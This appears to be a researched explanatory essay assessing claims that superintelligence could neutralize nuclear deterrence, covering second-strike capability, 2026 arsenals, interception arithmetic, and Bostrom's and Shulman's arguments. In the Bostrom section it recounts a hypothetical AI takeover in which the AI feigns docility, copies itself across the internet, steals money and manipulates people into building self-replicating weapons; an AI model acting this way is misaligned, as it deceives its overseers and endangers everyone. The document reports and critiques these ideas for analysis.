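# Claims that superintelligence could neutralize nuclear deterrence, 2014–2026

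## What nuclear deterrence rests on and what it would take to escape it

Nuclear deterrence means threatening nuclear retaliation to dissuade another state from attacking, or from pressing demands its target could never accept. Since 2014, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, could escape that threat and dominate rivals that still have nuclear weapons. Critics, several of them nuclear specialists, have replied that arsenals are much harder to neutralize than these writers assume, or that rivals would have time to adapt.

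Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast how Russia's nuclear weapons restrain the United States. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, but Washington can push Moscow only so far because Moscow can raise the risk of nuclear war over anything that matters enough to it. An American government that no longer feared Russian retaliation would lose that reason for restraint.

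### Striking second

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if enough of it would still work afterwards. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter called this "a capability to strike second". It is now usually called second-strike capability, meaning a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. Two states that have this ability against each other are mutually vulnerable.

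Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, get a decision to retaliate made and communicated, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker needs to reliably stop the force at only one of these hurdles. Wohlstetter was arguing against people who judged deterrence by the number of weapons, such as the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter answered that the bombs would probably never leave the ground. Even with the bombers in extremely strong shelters at ten separate sites, he put each bomber's odds of surviving an attack at around one in a million.

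Most of the engineering effort has gone into surviving an attack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, sorts the methods into hardening, concealment and redundancy.

Missile silos rely on hardening. Their locations are known, but a warhead has to land very close to destroy one. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of doing so, and by 2017 Lieber and Press put the figure at about 90 percent. One warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would leave about 182 intact at the 1985 rate and about 20 at the 2017 rate. A second warhead at each silo would reduce the 20 to about two, provided the second shot's chances do not depend on the first. A silo's owner can also launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before it lands. A land-based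 missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which allows some time to respond, but a false alarm could lead a country to start a war by mistake.

Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles and survive by hiding. Crews park them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. Winter-Levy says this is because Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their roads. In most public models of an attack on these launchers, the attacker uses enough nuclear warheads to cover the whole area where a truck might be, rather than aiming at its exact position. Anything that shrinks that area reduces the number of warheads needed.

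Submarines can stay underwater for months, where radar can't reach them, and most analysts consider them the hardest nuclear forces to find. Even one that escapes matters, because an American submarine carries up to 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, or 80 to 100 warheads in total.

Bombers are the most exposed when parked. They survive by taking off in time or by scattering among airfields. Keeping many aloft is expensive, and Wohlstetter calculated that American bombers in 1956 spent about 4 percent of the month in the air. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that Ukrainian drones struck Russian bombers at their bases in 2025, reducing the fleet from about 67 to about 60. Russia dispersed significant numbers of the aircraft to other airfields that year.

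Redundancy means having several of these forces, so that an attacker has to solve several unrelated problems at the same time. Lieber and Press (2016) argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that by the mid-1960s, the number and variety of targets had made it impossible for either superpower to disarm the other. They attribute that stalemate to the technology of the time. When they reran the Cold War models in 2006 with modern accuracy, even Russia's arsenal appeared vulnerable to an American first strike that used no advanced AI. They also concede that many countries could make their forces much safer, given time and motivation.

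### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 are below. The military stockpile excludes retired warheads, and "deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
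| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from their launchers, so a surprise attack would meet a very different force from an attack during a crisis. About 480 of the 620 warheads in the Chinese column are for intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles, and most of the rest are for a regional missile that cannot reach the United States. Of the 475 launchers, 320 are new silos in three fields, and the Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into them. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are loaded has to hit them all.

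Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the Pentagon projects China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. They consider this feasible, but say it depends on how many silos China fills and how much plutonium it makes. Chinese missile units now practise firing before incoming missiles can hit their positions, and China is developing an early-warning system.

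No treaty now caps any of these forces. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement (Cook, 2026, *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*). That November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders held their first three-way summit, where they reaffirmed that nuclear war is neither feasible nor desirable (Cabello, 2026, *¿Hacia una nueva era nuclear?*).

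Analysts disagree about how much of an arsenal must survive a first strike for deterrence to hold. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled Chinese retaliation against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found it far from assured in every case. Beijing accepted that uncertainty, which suggests it thought a modest chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. The Chinese writers surveyed in CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) mostly argue that China need not match the American arsenal as long as mutual vulnerability holds. They add that if the stronger side starts to undermine that vulnerability, the weaker side must build up its forces.

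### Four ways round a second strike

Lalwani described three technical routes. The attacker can destroy the weapons, stop the launch order, or intercept the missiles in flight.

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Strategists call it a splendid first strike if it leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. To achieve that, the attacker has to find every silo, missile truck and submarine and hit them all at nearly the same time, while the enemy does all it can to hide them.

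Stopping the order means attacking nuclear command and control, the people, networks and procedures used to decide on and transmit a launch order. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* stated decades ago that this system must survive the attack it is meant to deter. The American system has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, and some states bury command bunkers as deep as 700 metres. Winter-Levy thought cyberattack was the most plausible way for AI to help disable such systems, though perhaps only to buy time for the rest of the strike. Even cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may instruct the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders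 were dead.

Cost has long been an obstacle to interception. The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to neutralize a weapon, divided by what the other side spent to field it. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, the American general Glenn Kent recalls leading a 1960s study which concluded that, however much the United States spent on limiting damage, the Soviet Union could overwhelm those defenses by spending less to enlarge its attack. The ratio was therefore above one, and this finding pushed American policy towards securing the country's own second strike.

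In practice an attacker would combine all three approaches. Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe an American "damage-limitation" strategy against China that would involve strikes on Chinese nuclear forces on land and at sea, strikes on the command system that launches them, and missile defences against whatever China still managed to fire.

The fourth route is political and involves changing the decision to retaliate. Wohlstetter treated making that decision and communicating it as a single hurdle, but either can fail without the other. Even if the missiles are intact and the radio links work, someone still has to choose to fire. An attacker might persuade that person that retaliation is pointless, deceive them about who attacked, or put someone else in the post beforehand. Winter-Levy describes bargaining between nuclear powers as a contest of nerves more than of strength, which suggests why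 this route should be considered alongside the technical ones.

### How many warheads would arrive

The arithmetic that connects destruction and interception is short. Let N be the number of warheads the victim starts with, k the share the attacker destroys before launch, and d the share of the remainder that the defence intercepts. Then N(1 − k) warheads get off the ground, and the expected number that arrive is

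**N(1 − k)(1 − d)**

An attacker that could destroy 95 percent of an arsenal before launch (k = 0.95) and intercept 90 percent of the warheads that remained (d = 0.90) would be far better than any that exists. Against an arsenal close to China's, with N = 600, 30 warheads would survive to be launched and three could be expected to arrive. Each warhead has a 0.5 percent chance of getting through, so if their fates are independent, the chance that none does is 0.995^600, or about 5 percent. Against Russia's stockpile of 4,400, the same attacker could be expected to let through 22.

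Stopping every warhead is much harder than these percentages suggest. To have a 95 percent chance that none of the 30 launched warheads arrives, the defence would need a probability of about 0.998 of stopping each one. American planners in the 1990s aimed much lower, according to Wilkening's *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999), which also treats each warhead as a separate trial. Their national system was meant to handle attacks of 4 to 20 warheads, and its official standard amounted to a 67 percent chance of stopping all 20.

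Failures are correlated, so the 5 percent figure could be too high or too low. Suppose the interceptors in the example have a 90 percent chance of all working and a 10 percent chance of all failing. The expected number of arrivals is still three, but now either nothing arrives or all thirty do. An attacker who knew only the average could not tell whether it faced these odds or those in the original example.

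Wilkening calls the causes common mode failures. For example, the radar may never find the warhead, or the software may mistake it for a decoy. Firing more interceptors does not help in these cases. If each shot has an 80 percent chance of a kill and the defence fires four independent shots at a warhead, the chance of a hit is above 99.8 percent, but if the sensors track and identify only 95 percent of warheads, the overall chance cannot exceed 95 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a test that an American interceptor failed because of a battery problem apparently common to every interceptor of two types. The enemy can also cause such failures deliberately, since a decoy that fools one sensor will probably fool others like it.

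The value of k is just as uncertain. Leitenberg (2026) objects to describing counterforce capability as something a state either has or lacks. The result depends on how the victim has hardened and dispersed its forces, on the attacker's accuracy and tactics, and on whether the victim waits out the attack or fires first. Governments keep their strike plans secret, so any value of k in a public argument is an assumption. The formula also omits the political route entirely, because it assumes that somebody gives the order.

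### What "escaping deterrence" can mean

Writers who say that superintelligence would neutralize nuclear deterrence may be making any of three claims, and none of the three guarantees the others.

- A **disarming capability** is the ability to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before they are used.
- **Invulnerability** is being able to suffer a rival's full retaliation without unacceptable damage.
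- A **usable advantage** is one that leaders would trust and act on, and that gets a rival to concede.

Several AI terms recur in the arguments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, though each writer sets the threshold differently. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. It matters here mainly because it could leave a rival very little time to respond. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output once AI and robots can build more robots and factories without human labour. It could lower costs, including the cost of interceptors. RAND, the American research institute, uses "wonder weapon" for an AGI-enabled weapon or system that suddenly confers a decisive military advantage.

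The most demanding term is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that whether an actor has such an advantage depends on what everyone else has, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. A state able to devastate any other country could still lack a decisive strategic advantage if one of those countries could devastate it in return.

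## New inventions as the route: Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014)

Bostrom thought that a project controlling the world's first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. He worried mainly about an AI that seizes power for itself, and he never worked through how anyone would disarm a nuclear-armed state. But many later writers have relied on a central idea of his book, that a superintelligence would invent something existing defences cannot stop.

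### How a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom calls the period in which AI goes from human level to strong superintelligence the "takeoff". If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. If it takes an intermediate length of time, either outcome is possible. He thinks a slow takeoff is less likely than a fast or medium one, but does not rule it out.

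To estimate how far ahead the leader might be, Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The runner-up was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Leads of a few months to a few years therefore seem typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

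The gap in ability can widen even if the lead in months stays the same. Bostrom gives the example of a year-long takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. After that it mostly improves itself, and it reaches strong superintelligence three months later. The leader gets there in month 12, three months before the follower's AI begins to drive its own improvement and six months before it reaches strong superintelligence. Bostrom thinks this would let the leader disable competing projects and make its control permanent.

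In this example, the leader is the only one with strong superintelligence for six months. If the follower is a nuclear power, the leader has those six months to design, build and deploy a way to neutralize the follower's arsenal, unless the leader can stop the follower's AI project without provoking a nuclear response.

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small project could get so far ahead without a very abrupt jump. He pointed out that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that very fast progress could give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but he expected the world to be much better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. Officials and experts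 now regularly compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, so complete surprise looks less likely than it did in 2014.

### Six superpowers and a takeover

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that a superintelligence would have: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Hacking might let it hijack military robots, and technology research might let it create a powerful military force. He defines these abilities relative to everyone else's, so an AI has the technology research superpower only if it is substantially better at research than the rest of civilization combined. A state's superintelligence would not qualify if a rival state had one that was only slightly weaker.

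The takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that can improve itself. In the second, it improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent. In the third, it prepares in secret, perhaps by pretending to be docile while it copies itself across the internet and earns or steals money. In the fourth, it no longer needs secrecy, and it strikes.

The main weapon in this scenario comes from molecular manufacturing, the building of things atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. Bostrom borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of how an AI might develop this technology. The AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and gets somebody to mix the vials that arrive, by paying or tricking them. The proteins form a crude machine that can take instructions, perhaps through sound vibrations,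 and this machine builds better ones. Eventually the AI can scatter self-copying devices around the world at concentrations too low to detect. At a set time, devices everywhere produce nerve gas or tiny robots that hunt people.

Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on these details. He expects a superintelligence to devise a better plan than any human could, so he treats a scenario like this as a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently it could succeed. He also mentions slower methods, such as manipulating financial markets or hacking into existing weapons. In the preface, he writes that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong."

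### What Bostrom says about nuclear weapons

Nuclear arsenals play no part in the takeover, and Bostrom leaves the reader to work out why. The AI does not need to find the missiles, because it kills the people who would fire them and destroys any automatic systems capable of intelligent resistance. If someone survived to order a launch, it is hard to see what they would target, since an AI with copies in many places has no equivalent of a capital city. Bostrom does not discuss harder cases, such as the crew of a submerged submarine, who breathe air made on board and might be out of reach of anything spreading on the surface.

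Bostrom comes closest to discussing retaliation in a later chapter, about a world that already has several superintelligent powers. If the decision-makers are digital minds, a counterattack that killed nine tenths of the aggressor's population would scarcely deter it, because backups could replace the dead immediately. Minds with unlimited lifespans might also tolerate ruined infrastructure, since they could rebuild it. This argument that an aggressor could be invulnerable to retaliation does not apply to a government whose citizens are biological.

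Elsewhere Bostrom assumes that deterrence works. He suggests that a powerful state might destroy a foreign AI project that it could not acquire, especially if the host country lacked an effective deterrent. This implies that a leading state with nuclear weapons could use them to deter an attack on its own project.

Bostrom's clearest description of a disarming capability is hypothetical. He imagines a nation so advanced that it could "safely disarm all other nations at the press of a button", with no deaths and almost no damage. He says this would make a first strike much more tempting. But he assumes the button exists in order to ask whether a government would press it, and he calls the technology "almost magical".

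### The American monopoly and reasons for restraint

Bostrom's main historical comparison is with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He thinks the country may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's bomb programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have favoured nuclear threats for a few years, and the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union at once, though Bostrom wonders how serious von Neumann was.

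The other option was to trade the monopoly for a stronger international government. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an attempt at this, would have put nuclear technology under a United Nations agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected it because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

The hardline option might not have worked. One participant in Grace's discussion argued that even the few bombs available in the first year might have let the United States dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, that its air defences might have stopped the bombers, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The opportunity was brief in any case. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, another online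 discussion, thinks it had ended by 1953, when the Soviets had enough warheads to retaliate.

The two cases also differ greatly, because in 1945 only the leader had nuclear weapons, whereas a state with superintelligence would face rivals that have had them for decades. The nuclear monopoly is evidence that a government may leave a big military lead unused, but it is weak evidence about whether a lead in AI could overcome a nuclear arsenal.

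Bostrom gives several reasons why a government might hold back. The more territory a state has, the less it values gaining more, so it would not normally risk all its land for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much, even though the bet would leave it the same size on average. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would be indifferent to that bet and would accept one with slightly better odds. Humans also follow moral rules regardless of the payoff, and hesitate to act irreversibly when they cannot foresee the results.

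Conspirators have to worry about each other too. If 60 people in a group of 100 seize power, 35 of them could then exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the remaining 15. Each of the original 100 therefore has some reason to leave the existing rules alone. A unified AI would not have this problem. Finally, even with a nuclear monopoly, a war of conquest in the 1940s would have caused almost unthinkable human and moral harm.

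Superior technology would reduce the costs, and good advice from a superintelligence might clear up some of the confusion. But a government that merely used a superintelligence would still face most of the other restraints. Bostrom accepts this for internal rivalries, noting that a group that controlled the AI might still fear a coup by some of its members.

Shulman (2011) concluded that the historical record provides little evidence about whether leaders would give up or delay a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger risk of global catastrophe. The scientists who built the atomic bomb considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to decide whether to give up the bomb to avoid that risk.

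### Earlier versions in Drexler and Yudkowsky

Bostrom took the idea of molecular manufacturing from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had considered how states might use it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. He argued that the first state to have them could very quickly create a decisive military force. He also noted that nanomachines and AI, unlike bombs, which can only destroy, could help a government infiltrate and control another country. Drexler was confident that assemblers would be built, because he thought physics allowed them and competitors would pursue them. He argued that they would make conquest possible, but did not predict that it would happen.

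The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a later book by Drexler and two co-authors, raises the possibility of nanotechnology weapons that could devastate the world as thoroughly as a nuclear war. Such weapons would add another means of mass destruction without protecting anyone from nuclear weapons. In a 1997 paper for the Foresight Institute, Mark Gubrud wrote that nuclear explosives had produced a stalemate. He expected self-replicating manufacturing or fully automated arms production to make a confrontation between rough equals unstable instead, because each side would feel pressure to begin a full-scale build-up before the other.

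Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, was concerned with the AI itself. He thought people underestimated intelligence because they pictured a clever professor. They therefore found it reasonable to say that intelligence was no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". He argued that humans, who lacked the claws and armour of other animals, had won by inventing weapons that lions and wolves could not have anticipated. He expected a superintelligence to defeat humans in the same way.

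Yudkowsky guessed that an AI might need about a week to get from solving protein folding to molecular manufacturing. He said this was speculative and that he did not know which methods would work. He was more confident that AI could improve very suddenly. He considered this the most probable outcome, but refused to give narrow confidence intervals.

### Can an unknown invention beat a known defence?

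These arguments share three premises: a superintelligence could discover almost any technology that physics permits, one of those technologies would defeat the defence in question, and the leader could develop and deploy it before its rivals adapted. The arguments do not depend on identifying the technology in advance.

History offers some support for this. The atomic bomb upset the military balance within a few years, and few people in 1935 could have described it. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the next century's inventions. It adds that scientists have predicted some inventions decades or even centuries ahead, so trying to predict them is not hopeless. In Grace's discussion, one participant cited Cortés and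 Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and local allies contributed much to those conquests.

The nuclear balance has also changed through ordinary engineering. Lieber and Press found that an American submarine-launched warhead was far more likely to destroy a silo in 2017 than in 1985. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, possibly including new weapons of mass destruction. If they are right, several changes as large as the improvement in warheads could arrive before a rival finished building its next class of submarine.

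Nobody can check an argument about an invention that does not exist. If an expert shows that one proposed weapon would fail, a supporter can always reply that a superintelligence would think of another. Bostrom's idea of a lower bound has the same problem, because a scenario sets a lower bound only if it would work.

One part of the molecular manufacturing scenario has held up well. In 2008 some people doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, but by 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was nowhere near superintelligent, could predict the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. But going from those predictions to a general-purpose molecular factory is a much larger step. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an investigation of the later steps that drew on the experimental physicist Philip Moriarty, examines whether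 the whole route is a dead end. Other critics expect the route to take years of laboratory research, which would be hard to do in secret. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that access to equipment would limit a superintelligence's advantage where design and modelling cannot replace physical experiments.

Bostrom says much less about manufacture, deployment and testing. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and by his own account the vast majority were construction workers or building operators. Its scientists could also test their bomb in New Mexico before anyone used it in war. An attacker could test a new submarine detector on its own submarines, but it could not rehearse destroying a rival's whole arsenal. A flaw shared by every copy of the new weapon might appear only during the attack.

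In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale asks several questions about any proposed route, including whether experts consider its technology plausible, what materials it needs, how long it would take and what could counter it. The mail-order scenario needs few materials and, by Yudkowsky's guess, very little time. But it depends on a fundamental breakthrough, and nobody can assess the countermeasures to a machine that hasn't been designed.

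Yudkowsky also thought offence had been stronger than defence for most of history, which counts against the argument when the defender has nuclear weapons. He gave the example that guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests. He wrote that no shield can yet deflect a nuclear explosion, so countries rely on a balance of terror. If offence is easier, a rival's old warheads should remain dangerous even to a much more advanced opponent. That opponent's best answer is to strike first, which is also offence, but then it has to find every weapon.

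The argument is a good reason not to assume that today's arsenals will deter forever. But it can't be used to estimate how likely deterrence is to fail, or how soon, and a government would need to know both before relying on the argument.

### From an AI to a state

A government that uses AI faces different problems from an AI acting for itself. It has a population to protect and usually wants to rule or bargain with other countries, so a weapon that kills everyone is no use to it. Its leaders also have to trust the new system enough to risk their cities on it. But a government doesn't need to trick a stranger into mixing vials, because it already has laboratories, factories, satellites and armed forces.

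Drexler later emphasized the distinction himself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk at EA Global, he argued that AI services are the short path to superintelligence, and that a superintelligent system need not be an agent. A government could in principle use such a service to design weapons, even if the AI had no goals of its own. Later writers on AI strategy mostly picture a government using the AI, as Drexler did in 1986, but many have kept Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence would find a way.

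Yudkowsky used that assumption for a different purpose in his chapter. He called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption", meaning that engineers should reject any AI design that would be dangerous in a system that could do anything. Overestimating an AI's power is a way for engineers to be careful, but a president who attacks a nuclear power because of such an overestimate could lose the country.

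## Mass production as the route: Shulman's argument and its successors

Bostrom's argument depends on an invention that nobody can yet describe. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has advised the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks the sheer quantity of weapons could be enough. If AI can do the work of engineers and factory workers, a country could build robots that build more robots. After enough rounds, it could have so many weapons that a rival's nuclear missiles would no longer deter it. Shulman suspects that something like molecular manufacturing is possible, but he leaves it out of his argument because he thinks he can reach many of the same conclusions with less disputed technology.

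Shulman made the case in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published in two parts as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He returned to it in June 2024 in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, where he said more about nuclear weapons.

### From AI labour to robots that build robots

Shulman's argument starts with the price of a leading AI chip, which was about $30,000 in 2024. He estimated that such a chip had roughly the computing power of a human brain. A professional who charges $100 an hour earns $30,000 in 300 hours, so a chip with software that could do the same work would pay for itself in under two weeks of continuous running. Shulman concedes that building chip factories in a hurry would raise the price, but thinks the margin is large enough to cover the increase.

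Physical work is harder because the world has few robots. Manufacturers make only a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year, and Shulman thinks poor control software is the main constraint. AI could improve the software quickly, but someone would still have to build the robots, so in the first phase AI would direct people. An untrained worker could wear a smartphone on a headset and follow instructions from an AI that understood every step of the process.

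Those workers would convert the car industry, which makes over 60 million cars a year, to robot production. Shulman estimates that the same mass of machinery would make about a billion human-sized robots a year, and that an industry ten times larger could make 10 billion. The first estimate is plausible by mass, since 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each would allow 90 kilograms per robot, though he notes that good robots cost more per kilogram than cars. He cites as a precedent the American conversion to arms production in the Second World War, which took several years without AI.

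After that, growth depends on the doubling time, which is how long a set of robots, factories, chips and power plants takes to produce another set. To double everything in a year, a factory has to pay for itself in one year instead of ten, which raises the capital cost of whatever it makes about tenfold. Shulman expects larger scale, better technology and the disappearance of most wages to offset this. He concludes that the number of robots would at first double in less than a year, and later in months. In very sunny places, the best solar panels already take only about eight months to generate the energy used to make them, and he thinks another tenfold improvement could cut the doubling time for energy to about one month.

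Shulman cites living things as evidence that physics allows such speeds. Some cyanobacteria double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, and an industrial economy is very complicated. Shulman accepted the trend but blamed much of it on scarce food and slow learning. He said well-fed farm chickens outgrow wild adults in six weeks, and a new robot could copy skills that take a child years to learn. His answer works better for animals than for industry, because industry depends on chip plants, whose equipment comes from a long chain of specialist suppliers in several countries.

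Shulman thought it more likely than not that this economic transition would clearly begin within 20 years. He was more tentative about its consequences for nuclear deterrence.

### What Shulman says about nuclear weapons

The nuclear argument takes up only a few sentences of the 2024 interview. Shulman says that once production has grown by several orders of magnitude, a country could have thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Leopold Aschenbrenner also used this idea in an essay that month. Shulman adds that the country could have equally large numbers of tiny drones to slip behind a rival's lines, find the rival's nuclear weapons and sabotage them. If the rival was "one or two years behind technologically", he says, it might be "no contest".

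By this he means that the leader might be able to disable the rival's armed forces without suffering or causing significant casualties, not just come out of a nuclear war in better shape than the enemy. The drones would disarm the rival and the interceptors would stop any weapons the drones missed, so neither would have to work perfectly.

In the second part of the Patel interview, Shulman says that AI might also find hidden submarines and truck-mounted missiles by interpreting sensor data better, allowing an attacker to strike them first. He is mostly describing how rogue AIs might help human allies take power, but a government could use the same methods. He says that a major power left out of the industrial expansion would be "helpless" against one that had gone through it.

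His main evidence from past wars is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he puts the casualty ratio at hundreds or a thousand to one in the coalition's favour. He attributes much of this to guided weapons that reliably hit their targets. The war shows what a few decades of progress in guidance and sensors can do to tanks and aircraft, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. An army that destroys 99 percent of the enemy's tanks has won, but the same success rate against Russia's nuclear stockpile would leave 44 warheads.

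Shulman imagines small machines by the trillion. A trillion of them spread over the world's oceans would come to about 2,800 per square kilometre, so a detector would not need a long range to find a submarine. It would still need a power source and some way to report through seawater, which blocks most radio, and Shulman offers no design for such a detector.

Firing thousands of interceptors at one warhead would add little to firing a handful, and would not overcome the common-mode failures that Wilkening described. Thousands per missile would be useful mainly because enough of them would be in the right place, and because the defence could shoot at every decoy instead of working out which objects are real. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit.

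### How fast could an automated economy grow?

Shulman's doubling times are mostly rough calculations. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has tried to estimate them from industrial data. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Binder assumes that such an AI could operate robots and that nobody invents anything else.

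He starts from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, a smelter needs electricity, ore and machining to make aluminium, and an aircraft factory needs the aluminium. Other tables record how much equipment each industry holds. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann uses these figures to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if all its output went into copying it.

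If that rate is g, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a more technical account, Binder's central estimate for an economy running its equipment at wartime intensity is 0.788 a year, a doubling time of 10 or 11 months. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still under two years. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets producers change their methods, such as by using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

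These speeds apply to an economy already made up of the right factories. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its total output for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder thinks they are in effect predicting that AI won't automate everything, because his data make slow growth unlikely once machines can replace all workers. That seems to describe the disagreement correctly, although chip production is a weak point in his case for fast growth. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that it may be impossible to scale up such a complex industry quickly, however much is spent. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of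 the equipment the economy needs, but said he had not investigated the problem in detail.

*The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, suggests that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. It was published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to speed up later than AI, and more slowly at first. They describe three stages: AI directing human workers, then autonomous robot factories, then nanotechnology. At the last stage, the argument again depends on an invention that nobody has demonstrated.

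Binder also says an automated economy would outproduce any rival "in every kind of weapon", and would need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers, so a small country could outgun a populous one. He points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. He does not discuss how anyone would overcome a nuclear arsenal, and a fourfold lead looks much too small for that. The United States already has a much larger economic lead over Russia, and Russia still deters it.

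### Counting interceptors

Suppose a country wants 1,000 interceptors, the bottom of Shulman's range, for each of a rival's 600 missiles, or 600,000 in total. If it makes 600 in the first year and doubles its output every year, it will have made 600 × (2^n − 1) after n years. That is 306,600 after nine years and 613,800 after ten, so the project takes about ten years.

If it starts at the same pace, 50 a month, but doubles its output every month, the total after n months is 50 × (2^n − 1), which passes 600,000 during the fourteenth month. Starting with ten times the output would matter much less than the doubling time. It would save a little over three doublings, cutting the ten years to about seven and the fourteen months to about eleven.

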